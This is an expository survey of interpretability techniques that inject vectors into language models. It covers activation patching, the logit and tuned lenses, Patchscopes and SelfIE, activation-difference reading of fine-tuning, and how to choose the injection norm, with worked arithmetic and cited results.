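# Injecting vectors into language models to read and change their internal states

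## What it means to inject a vector into a language model

A language model normally receives text. Software splits the text into short pieces, looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next piece. The layers do the same arithmetic on a vector whether or not it came from a word, so someone with access to the model's internals can inject a vector, which means supplying it directly, either in place of the one looked up for a word or partway through the layers. Researchers do this to change how a model behaves, or to learn what a vector from a model's own computation contains by getting a model to describe it in words.

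### One token's path through a transformer

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for inspecting and altering a model's internals. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its token embedding. The length of this vector is the model's width. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600.

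The embedding is the starting value of a running sum. Each layer computes an update and adds it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + the layer's update

The running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. A 50-token prompt produces 2,400 hidden states across GPT-2's 48 layers. A researcher can take a vector from any of these states or inject one at any of their locations.

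Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from the hidden states at other positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Attention at a given position can use only that position and earlier ones. In "The Colosseum is in", the hidden state at the final "in" can include information from the whole phrase, but the one at "Colosseum" contains nothing about "is in". An injected vector can therefore affect its own position and later ones, including the text the model then generates, but not earlier positions.

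In most current models, each sublayer works on a copy of the hidden state normalized to a standard size, while the running sum itself is not rescaled. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position, but generation uses only the last one to choose a token, which is added to the end of the text before the model runs again.

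### Length and direction

Two measurements come up often. The norm of a vector is its length, so the norm of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, because the vectors point the same way, even though the second is twice as long. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, because the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1.

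An injected vector's length matters as well as its direction, because each layer reads a normalized copy of the running sum but adds its update to the sum itself. Suppose a layer's update is (1, −1). Added to (3, 4), it gives (4, 3), a turn of about 16 degrees. Added to (30, 40), which has the same direction, it gives (31, 39), a turn of less than 2 degrees. Later layers can therefore barely modify an injected vector that is much longer than the model's usual hidden states, and their updates overwhelm one that is much shorter.

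### Any vector fits, but not every vector makes sense

A transformer can process vectors that don't correspond to any token. GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 token embeddings in a 1,600-dimensional space, but its layers can process any other point in that space too. Google researchers Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) relied on this in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They placed a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input of a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed) and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt. A five-vector soft prompt for the 11-billion-parameter version of the model T5 contains 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector, which is T5's width.

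Soft prompts show that a model can respond usefully to vectors that don't correspond to any word, but gradient descent optimized those vectors for their effect on that particular model. A model is not guaranteed to respond usefully to a vector obtained in another way, even if the vector contains a lot of information.

A thought experiment in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) explains why. It describes a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vectors it receives. Rotation loses no information. A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which has the same norm, and a quarter turn back recovers the original. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0, so a component tuned to the direction (3, 4) would not respond to (−4, 3). In such a model, a hidden state moved from layer 10 to layer 20 would have the right width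 and norm and keep all its information, but layer 20 would not compute anything meaningful from it.

There are reasons to expect real transformers not to do this. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a vector stays the same by default, and nostalgebraist argued that this tends to keep the layers in a common coordinate system. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), whose *SelfIE* method has a model describe its own hidden states, hypothesized that the additive structure produces a unified representation across layers, and therefore expected a vector from one layer to remain interpretable at another.

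Measurements support a weaker version of that idea, in which layers share a coordinate system approximately, and mostly with their neighbours. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the covariance of hidden states, meaning how the entries of the vectors vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B, an open research model. The covariance drifts steadily as the layers get further apart and often changes sharply at the last one. Two entries with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. A decoder fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss, and the loss grew as the covariances diverged (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity).

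The effect of an injected vector also depends on which directions later layers use. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, found that layers pass some features along by writing them into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions, and a component that reads only from it is unaffected by the rest of the vector, however informative the rest may be.

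### Locating, reading and writing

Activation patching, the oldest of these techniques, is used to find where in a model something happens. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, then run it on the second but replace a chosen activation with the saved one. They check whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat the test at other layers and positions.

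Patching tests only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model handles the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show where it selects which fact to recall. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components together, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

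Reading and writing both inject a vector into a model, but for different purposes. In reading, researchers inject a hidden state from a real run and use the text the receiving model generates about it as evidence about the vector. In writing, they can inject a vector from any source, and they test whether it changes the model's behaviour as intended.

Reading is the more demanding use, because the receiving model adds knowledge of its own. Suppose a researcher injects a hidden state for "France" into the prompt "The capital of X is", at the position of "X", and the model continues with "Paris". The vector may have held only enough to identify France, with the remaining layers supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) state this limit in *Patchscopes*, explaining that a correct answer shows that the receiving computation can decode the information from the vector,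 but not that the vector itself stores all of it. The procedure does rule out help from the original prompt, because only the one vector is transferred.

### A general notation

*Patchscopes* also supplies a notation that covers nearly every method of this kind. Four items identify the vector:

- a source prompt S
- a token position i in that prompt
- a model M
- a source layer ℓ

Five more specify where it goes and in what form:

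- a receiving prompt T
- a position i′ in that prompt, held by a placeholder token
- a map f, applied to the vector on the way
- a receiving model M′, which may be the same model as M
- an injection layer ℓ′

Writing h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, and h′ for the hidden states of the receiving run, the whole intervention is one replacement:

h′(i′, ℓ′) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

The receiving model computes as usual up to layer ℓ′, replaces the hidden state at the placeholder with the new vector, and then continues. The vector goes in unchanged if f is the identity, but if the two models differ in width, f must convert the vector to the receiving model's width. *Patchscopes* numbers layers from 1, and Chen and colleagues use layer 0 for the token embeddings, so replacing a token embedding is the case ℓ′ = 0. Some methods, mostly those meant to change a model's internal states,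 add the vector to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it.

Two well-known tools turn out to be special cases. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and sends it straight to the final step of the model. In full, the model computes

logits = Norm(h + all remaining updates) × W

where W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens drops the updates:

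logits = Norm(h) × W

This is injection with f as the identity and ℓ′ as the last layer. The receiving prompt has no effect because no attention layers remain after the injection to bring in information from it. The output is a ranking of single tokens, which roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at the layer the vector came from. In GPT-2, these predictions gradually converge on the model's final prediction in later layers.

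The logit lens can mislead about what the model uses. Lincroft and colleagues applied it to the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But patching that same state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the completion from "Rome" to "Paris". On some models the lens hardly works. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and in BLOOM and OPT 125M the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

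They traced the failures to two causes and built the tuned lens to correct both. If the missing updates are far from zero on average, leaving them out shifts the vector away from anything the final step normally receives, so the tuned lens adds a learned constant b. And because the coordinate system drifts, it multiplies by a learned matrix A:

logits = Norm(A h + b) × W

The tuned lens is injection at the last layer with a learned affine f, which multiplies by a matrix A and then adds a vector b. Each layer gets its own A and b. Training starts from the identity, which is the logit lens, and adjusts A and b, while the model stays frozen, until the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

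The same scheme holds soft prompts and patching, with the source left blank where the vector comes from no prompt:

| Technique | Where the vector comes from | Map f | Receiving prompt | Injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | another run of the model | identity | differs from the source in one fact | same as source layer |
| Logit lens | any layer | identity | has no effect | last |
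| Tuned lens | any layer | learned affine map | has no effect | last |
| Describing a hidden state | any layer | usually identity | a request containing a placeholder | a free choice |
| Soft prompt | gradient descent | none | the task's own input | token embeddings |

### Where the techniques came from

Patching grew out of causal inference. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) treated individual neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps between input and output, and intervened on them to trace gender bias in language models. Researchers developed soft prompts to adapt one frozen model to many tasks without storing a new copy for each. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained a short prefix of vectors that later tokens could attend to as if it consisted of "virtual tokens".

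The two lines of work merged gradually. Future Lens, a 2023 method by Pal and colleagues, predicted several tokens ahead by moving a hidden state into a separate prompt, which in one version was a learned soft prompt. In 2024 *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE*, developed at the same time, turned this operation into a general way to get descriptions of hidden states in ordinary language. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not claim to have invented patching, but they called it "myopic" to use it only to locate information when the receiving model could put that information into words.

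Once the injection layer moves down from the last one, the layers above it do the decoding and the receiving prompt starts to matter. That gives the method its range, and it also gives whoever uses it a good deal to decide:

1. Which vector to inject: a hidden state (from which token and which source layer), a combination of several, or one found by gradient descent.
2. What norm to give it, and whether to subtract an average first.
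3. At which layer it should enter, and whether it should replace what is there or add to it.
4. What the receiving prompt should request, where the placeholder goes, and how many placeholders to use.
5. Whether to inject into the same model or a different one, and whether the vector needs a learned map on the way.
6. Whether to leave the receiving model as it is or train it to describe injected vectors.
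7. How to check that the output depends on the vector and not on the prompt or the receiving model's own guesses.

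## Asking an unmodified model to describe a hidden state

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to put it back into the model it came from, inside a prompt that leads the model to express it in words. This method doesn't change the model's weights or pass the vector through a learned map, so the output depends heavily on the prompt. Different prompts can extract the next few tokens, a single fact, a description of a person or thing, or a free summary.

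### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden state for "United States" is enough to get the name of the country's largest city. The steps are:

1. Run the source prompt, such as a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state at "States" after some layer. The last token of a name is the usual choice, because it is the first whose hidden state can include information from the whole name.
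2. Write a receiving prompt with a placeholder where the vector should go, such as "The largest city in x".
3. Run the receiving prompt up to the injection layer and replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and take the next token. Add it to the prompt and repeat, with the replacement still in force, until there is enough text to judge.

If the model continues with "New York City", the vector held at least enough to identify the country.

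### Upcoming tokens

A reading is easiest to check when the right answer is the model's own output. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, determines more than the next token. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at the final "in" to the last token of an unrelated prompt, at the same layer. They used four generic prompts, including "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If GPT-J then continued with "New York City", that one state was enough to produce the phrase.

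To test the token after next ("York"), they appended the next token ("New") to both runs. This makes some answers easy to guess, because "York" often follows "New". A table listing the most common successor of each token was right 20.1% of the time. At layer 14 the generic prompts did about the same, with 21.8% accuracy when the last token of the source text was under four characters long and 18.0% when it was longer.

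Pal and colleagues got much better results from the same hidden states by training a soft prompt of ten vectors for each layer. At layer 14, this raised the two figures to 46.9% and 52.1%. The hidden states therefore did contain information that the hand-written prompts had failed to bring out, so a failed reading is weak evidence that something is missing from a vector. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%, so confidence is a rough guide to which readings to trust.

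Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a hand-written prompt that suits the task better. It consists of a few arbitrary tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and then a placeholder:

man → man; 1135 → 1135; hello → hello; ?

The vector replaces the hidden state at "?", and the examples encourage the model to output whatever token the vector represents. The test measured how often this token matched the model's own next-token prediction, on 2,000 text samples and four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt's output matched more often than that of the logit lens or the tuned lens on every model. The prompt needed no training, and on LLaMA2 13B it worked about equally well with different example tokens.

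Part of the advantage comes from extra computation. The vector enters at the layer it came from and passes through all the remaining layers, as it did in the original run but with different text around it, whereas both lenses skip to the final step.

### Attributes of a person or thing

The prompt "The largest city in x" extracts a chosen attribute. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared prompts of this kind with linear probes on GPT-J, using 1,453 examples in 12 tasks. Each subject appeared in five excerpts from Wikipedia, and they took the vector from the last token of the subject's name. They kept only facts that GPT-J could complete from ordinary text, so that missing knowledge would not explain a wrong answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over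 all source layers.

| Task | Linear probe | Injection with a prompt | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Colour of a fruit's outside | 35.5 | 71.0 | injection |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 | injection |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | injection |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 | injection |
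| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 | injection |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 | injection |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |

Injection outperformed the probe on six tasks without any training data, but the researchers scored the two methods differently. For each source layer, they tried every injection layer and let the model write up to 20 tokens each time. They counted the example as correct if the answer appeared in any of those texts, but allowed the probe only one guess.

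GPT-J has 28 layers, which means 28 attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing the right word by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76% of the time. Attempts with the same vector are not independent, so luck would help less than this, but it could still matter in a task with few possible answers, such as naming the phase of a substance.

The probe could also only choose among answers that occurred in its training data, and six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Almost every company has a different chief executive, so the probe can't name one who wasn't in its training data, whatever the vector contains. The researchers left out seven other tasks on which the probe scored zero, including the capitals of countries and the fathers of famous people. The two methods performed about equally on tasks where the same answers recur, such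 as sports and positions. The comparison is good evidence that generating text is more flexible than choosing from a list, but weaker evidence that injection gets more information out of the vector.

Later results on newer models were lower. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated six of the tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They again counted a task item as correct if injection at any layer produced the right answer, and averaged over source layers 1 to 15. Injection got 38% right. The same model got 64% right when it received the source text and the question in words, with no injected vector. In another run they used only one source layer (15) and one injection layer (the first), and accuracy on the six tasks fell to between 4% and 22%. Results can therefore be poor for someone who picks one pair of layers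 without testing others. Because that run changed both the source layers and the scoring, it's unclear how much of the drop came from losing the extra attempts.

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest because trained readers have since done better. One averaged 64% in the test by Li and colleagues, and the readers in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on all four of the paper's main tasks. This progress is difficult to measure, however, because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, a reader can do well by reconstructing the source text from the vector and answering from that text alone.

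### Descriptions of people and things

A prompt written to extract one attribute can only reveal that attribute. To find out what a vector represents without choosing an attribute first, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt with three worked examples (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each followed by a short description) and a placeholder at the end. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the injected vector represents.

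They used this to trace how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, resolves a name to an entity. They took the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt, "Diana, Princess of Wales", from successive layers and injected each one at the layer it came from.

| Layer | What the model wrote | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
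| 4 | a title held by queens | a Princess of Wales, no one in particular |
| 5 | a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales | a Princess of Wales, no one in particular |
| 6 | Diana, her dates, her marriage and her charity work | Diana |

In the first layers, the state at "Wales" reflects little more than the word itself. As attention brings in "Princess of" and then "Diana", the description becomes more specific. The dates and charity work in the layer 6 description may come from the model's own knowledge rather than the vector. The change from a country to a title to a person is stronger evidence of what the vector contains, because the receiving prompt stayed the same.

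Different models can take different routes to the same entity. For "Will Smith", Vicuna's descriptions went from the Smithsonian museum to a rock band to the actor, while Pythia 12B's began with the gun maker Smith & Wesson. To check the pattern more widely, the researchers compared Vicuna's descriptions of 400 entities with those on Wikipedia. The overlap in wording rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for obscure entities than for famous ones.

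One likely cause of the decline is a flaw in the procedure, which the researchers call placeholder contamination. The layers below the injection layer still process the placeholder as the ordinary letter "x", and tokens generated later can attend to those early states as well as to the injected vector. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain to the right person by layer 6. From layer 7 onwards, the model described the letter instead of the vector's content, for example as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The problem is worse at later injection layers, because more layers have already processed the placeholder, and it affects long descriptions more than predictions of a single next token.

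### Free summaries

Chen and colleagues used a more open request. A chat model can repeat or summarize a message, so their method, SelfIE, puts a hidden state where the message would be. They ran it mainly on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an 80-layer chat model from Meta. In the receiving prompt, the user's message contains only the placeholder, repeated five times. The prompt also supplies the start of the assistant's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", and the model continues from there.

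They inject the same vector at all five placeholders at layer 3, whatever layer it came from. Injecting this early leaves the placeholder only a few layers to contaminate the result. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) replaces the placeholder's token embedding, so no layer processes the placeholder. It describes the injected vector as a soft prompt, although the vector comes from a real run rather than from gradient descent.

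The summaries can suggest intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. On a physics question about syrup, vectors from early layers produced text about the syrup being glittery, while vectors from later layers produced text about thickness and then viscosity. When the model invented a biography for a fictitious person called McQueen, the summaries moved from "Mc" and Scotland to a doctor called McLean, and then to a researcher in psychiatry.

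These examples are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing. The model may also have added details of its own, so Chen and colleagues compute a relevancy score for each word by comparing the word's probability with and without the injected vector.

They also ran a test with known answers, using TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Each item describes a scene, such as a bedroom with a closed wooden door, and some actions. The task is to identify an object's state at the end. They saved the hidden state at the last mention of the object and injected it into a prompt with instructions to choose between two named states, such as "open" and "closed", listed in random order. On 3,400 items, the model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on which layer the hidden state came from. This was about as accurate as a linear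 probe trained on 100 examples.

Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the objects' states, which is too generous. With two options, guessing gives about 50%. If the model can read the state in a fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

On this simple model, accuracies of 60% and 80% give k = 0.2 and k = 0.6, so the procedure read between a fifth and three fifths of the states. The result is still well above chance. General knowledge, such as that doors are usually closed, doesn't explain it, because the researchers balanced the data so that a probe given only the object or only the scene could do no better than guess.

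Smaller versions of the model did worse, mostly because they didn't follow the instruction to choose one of the two options. The 7-billion-parameter version gave some other answer 27% of the time and the 13-billion version 18%, compared with 4% for the largest. When they did choose one of the options, all three were about equally accurate. A poor score can therefore mean that the receiving model failed to follow the prompt or that it failed to decode the vector.

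### Differences between two models

The vector can also be the difference between two hidden states, which isolates whatever changed between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used this to find out what a model had learned from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller and usually more specific dataset).

Suppose the original model's hidden state for some word is (30, 40), and the fine-tuned model's is (31, 40). The two states point in nearly the same direction, so a description of either would mostly be about the word. Subtracting the original state from the fine-tuned one removes what they have in common and leaves only the effect of the fine-tuning, (1, 0).

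Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's. They did this for each of the first five tokens and averaged over all the samples:

δ(j) = average of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

where j is the token position. They then injected δ(j), multiplied by a number λ, into the fine-tuned model at the same layer, using the repeated-token prompt, and looked at the most likely next tokens.

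The procedure needed more care for a difference between hidden states than for an ordinary hidden state. A difference is usually much shorter than the states it comes from (in the example its norm is 1, against about 50), so the researchers scaled it up to the typical norm for that layer. They then tried 30 values of λ from 0.5 to 200 and had another language model pick the one that gave the largest set of related tokens. The example tokens in the prompt also affected the output, so they used three sets of examples and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. Ending the prompt with an extra arrow after the placeholder made the model output "?" almost every time, which looks like another case of placeholder contamination.

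The results often pointed to the training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its list contained "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks", "options" and "investments", and one trained on false facts about baking produced "Culinary". The useful tokens were not always the most likely. For the cat model, an arrow had 95% of the probability and "cat" ranked fifth.

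Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a language model graded the top 20 tokens at each of five positions. At the best position, it judged 20% to 80% of them relevant to the fine-tuning. Either model's average hidden state alone, measured the same way, produced far fewer relevant tokens than the difference between the two. The exact percentages depend on the grader, and three graders agreed only moderately on individual tokens, but the difference produced more relevant tokens with all three.

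The researchers also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the token lists and five queries to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent with fifty queries but no access to the internals did so in 39%. The first agent also had samples of text that the fine-tuned model wrote while the difference was being added to its hidden states, so the token lists alone don't account for its success. Karvonen and colleagues later gave the same kind of difference to a trained reader, which did about as well at identifying the subject of the training data.

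The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example in these datasets concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject, even when the text is about something else. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along δ with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while in two of three models predictions on ordinary text improved.

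That explanation also predicts where the method will fail. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace to read. The method therefore works best on models with narrow training, such as those researchers build for experiments, and finding no trace doesn't show that fine-tuning changed nothing.

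## Setting the size and offset of the injected vector

A receiving model can describe a direction well at one length and badly at another. In one test, researchers replaced a placeholder's token embedding with a direction representing code that responds to events, scaled to lengths 1, 2 and 3. A Llama model came close at length 2, describing the direction as a device that detects and reports an event, but it described a small hill at length 1 and a formal meeting at length 3.

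This example is from *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues. The direction is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild hidden states by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to be active on one kind of text. A feature's direction has no natural length, so anyone who injects it has to choose one.

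In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) showed that the usable range of vector lengths can be narrow. They injected features into Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and prompted it for the meaning of the word "X". For each feature, they tried 32 lengths from 0 to 200. When the vector was too short, the model's explanations contradicted each other. When it was too long, they became generic, describing the meaning as, for example, a word or phrase that refers to something specific. The text stayed fluent in both cases, so a reader who sees only one explanation can't easily tell that it has failed.

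They tried to find the right length automatically, using two measurements:

- **Self-similarity** is the cosine similarity between the feature and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, measured at layer 16. A low value suggests that little of the vector got through. But it keeps rising after the explanations have turned generic, so it can't identify the best length alone.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. It often dipped at lengths between 30 and 50, where the best explanation often appeared. Its lowest value was usually at a shorter length, though, and sometimes at zero.

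A score that subtracts entropy from self-similarity, after putting both on a common scale and weighting them, worked better than either measure alone. Another language model judged whether the explanations agreed with existing labels for the features. Agreement was about 54% with the three highest-scoring explanations and about 51% with all 32, so researchers can use the score to avoid reading most of them.

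### Why a long vector survives the early layers

Suppose a layer adds an update of norm 5 at right angles to an injected vector of norm n. By Pythagoras, the sum has norm √(n² + 25), and its cosine similarity to the original vector is

n / √(n² + 25)

The cosine similarity is 0.71 for n = 5, a turn of 45 degrees, and 0.999 for n = 100, a turn of about 3 degrees. After ten such updates, each perpendicular to all the others, it is 0.30 for n = 5 and 0.99 for n = 100.

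Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the hidden state, so the length of a vector that replaces that state barely affects what the next sublayer computes. The length matters in later layers, because it determines how much of the vector's original direction remains.

This may explain the large injection scale that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one trained to describe a hidden state and the other to rebuild it from the description. The describing model receives the hidden state in place of a token embedding. The researchers scale the state to length 1, then multiply it by a fixed number α, which in their open models is much larger than the norm of a typical token embedding. They hypothesize that a vector this long passes through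 the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use a state from the source layer. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but they say they have not studied the mechanism carefully.

One way to choose α is to fine-tune the describing model twice at each candidate value, once on the correct descriptions and once on randomly reassigned ones, and pick the value with the largest difference between the two final losses. This difference estimates how much information the model gets from the vector, because the model can learn the general style from reassigned descriptions but nothing about what a particular vector means. The test is imperfect because a very long vector also changes the loss before training starts.

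Across several open models, the best value was close to the 75th percentile of norms at the source layer:

α ≈ the norm that 75% of hidden states at the source layer fall below

This gives a reasonable starting point without a sweep. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that results depended noticeably on α, so a sweep may still be worth running.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a simpler calibration for vectors added to hidden states, in which strength is a multiple of the median hidden-state norm. The median is taken over the tokens of nine sentences, at the layer where the vector is added. A strength of 4 therefore adds a vector four times as long as a typical token's hidden state.

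A percentile or median of the hidden states' norms is safer than an average because a few states can have far larger norms than the rest, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in Gemma-3-27B. If four states have norms of 48, 50, 52 and 5,000, the average is about 1,288 and the median is 51.

### Adding instead of replacing

Replacing the placeholder's state requires a choice of length. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by adding the vector to the existing state, after rescaling it to the same norm:

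h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the placeholder's hidden state, v is the injected vector, and the bars denote the norm. For example, h = (3, 4) has norm 5 and v = (40, −30) has norm 50. Dividing v by its norm gives (0.8, −0.6), multiplying by 5 gives (4, −3), and adding h gives (7, 1). The original length of v doesn't affect the result, so the same formula works for ordinary hidden states, differences between states and SAE features.

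However, h′ is a mixture of h and v. In this example, the two are at right angles and the placeholder contributes as much as the injected vector, so the cosine similarity between h′ and v is only 0.71. Doubling the strength gives (3, 4) + (8, −6) = (11, −2) and raises the similarity to 0.89. When h and v are at right angles, the similarity at strength s is s / √(1 + s²).

Karvonen and colleagues adopted addition because of a problem they met while fine-tuning models to answer questions about injected vectors. At first they replaced the placeholder's state, as earlier work had done. The norm of that state as it reached the injection layer grew 20-fold when they injected at layer 0 (the first transformer layer) and 100,000-fold at layer 1. The growth at layer 1 occurred in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

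They report this growth but don't explain it. Perhaps training does little to keep the placeholder's state small because replacement discards it. With addition, the state remains part of the sum, and an enormous one would affect everything above it.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same norm-matched addition to explain SAE features, on the grounds that feeding a feature vector in directly as input would cause a "modality mismatch" and disrupt attention in the early layers. But replacement at the input has worked in natural language autoencoders and in the version of Karvonen and colleagues' method for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed Anthropic model, with the vector normalized and multiplied by a constant.

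*Building Better Activation Oracles*, by Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence against replacement. On Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the token embedding with a vector of fixed size did significantly worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer. The two methods also differ in layer and in how they set the vector's size, and they ran no formal ablation to separate these effects from that of replacement. Since the describing models in natural language autoencoders are sensitive to α, a poorly chosen α could explain at least some of the difference.

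Another result suggests that both addition and replacement can work after training. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) used a natural language autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B trained with norm-matched addition. The autoencoder's second model rebuilt hidden states from the descriptions, explaining about 75% of their variance. The autoencoders from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which use replacement, explained 60% to 80%. The models and training data differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

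### How much strength a trained reader needs

Bauer and colleagues also tried doubling the strength of norm-matched addition. Overall performance improved only slightly, but a score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models tend to give all tokens similar weight because, in ordinary text, a whole answer rarely depends on a single token. A longer vector may help counteract this.

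Much weaker injections can also work if the receiving model trains with them. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to explain SAE features. They added each feature to the hidden states of several prompt tokens, scaled to a fraction of those states' average norm, and used the same fraction in training and testing. Another language model judged whether each explanation agreed with an existing label. On 1,000 features that were not in the training data, the results were:

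| Strength (fraction of the average norm) | Explanations that agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% |
| 0.10 | 50.6% |
| 0.20 | 52.3% |
| 0.30 | 52.8% |
| 0.60 | 53.6% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% |

At a strength of 0.1, the altered state has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the feature if the original state was at right angles to it. The trained model could still read the feature about as well as at full strength. Blending the vector with the existing state instead of adding it also made little difference.

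Without fine-tuning, the same model's explanations agreed with the labels only 1.6% of the time. De Schamphelaere and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained Qwen3.6-27B to write text that would reproduce a given hidden state. They scored each text by the highest cosine similarity between the target state and any hidden state the text produced, and took the best of eight texts:

| Setup | Score |
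|---|---|
| Untrained model, nothing injected | 0.18 |
| Untrained model, norm-matched addition | 0.19 |
| Untrained model, replacement at twice the local norm (best of four layers) | 0.24 |
| Trained model, norm-matched addition | 0.82 |

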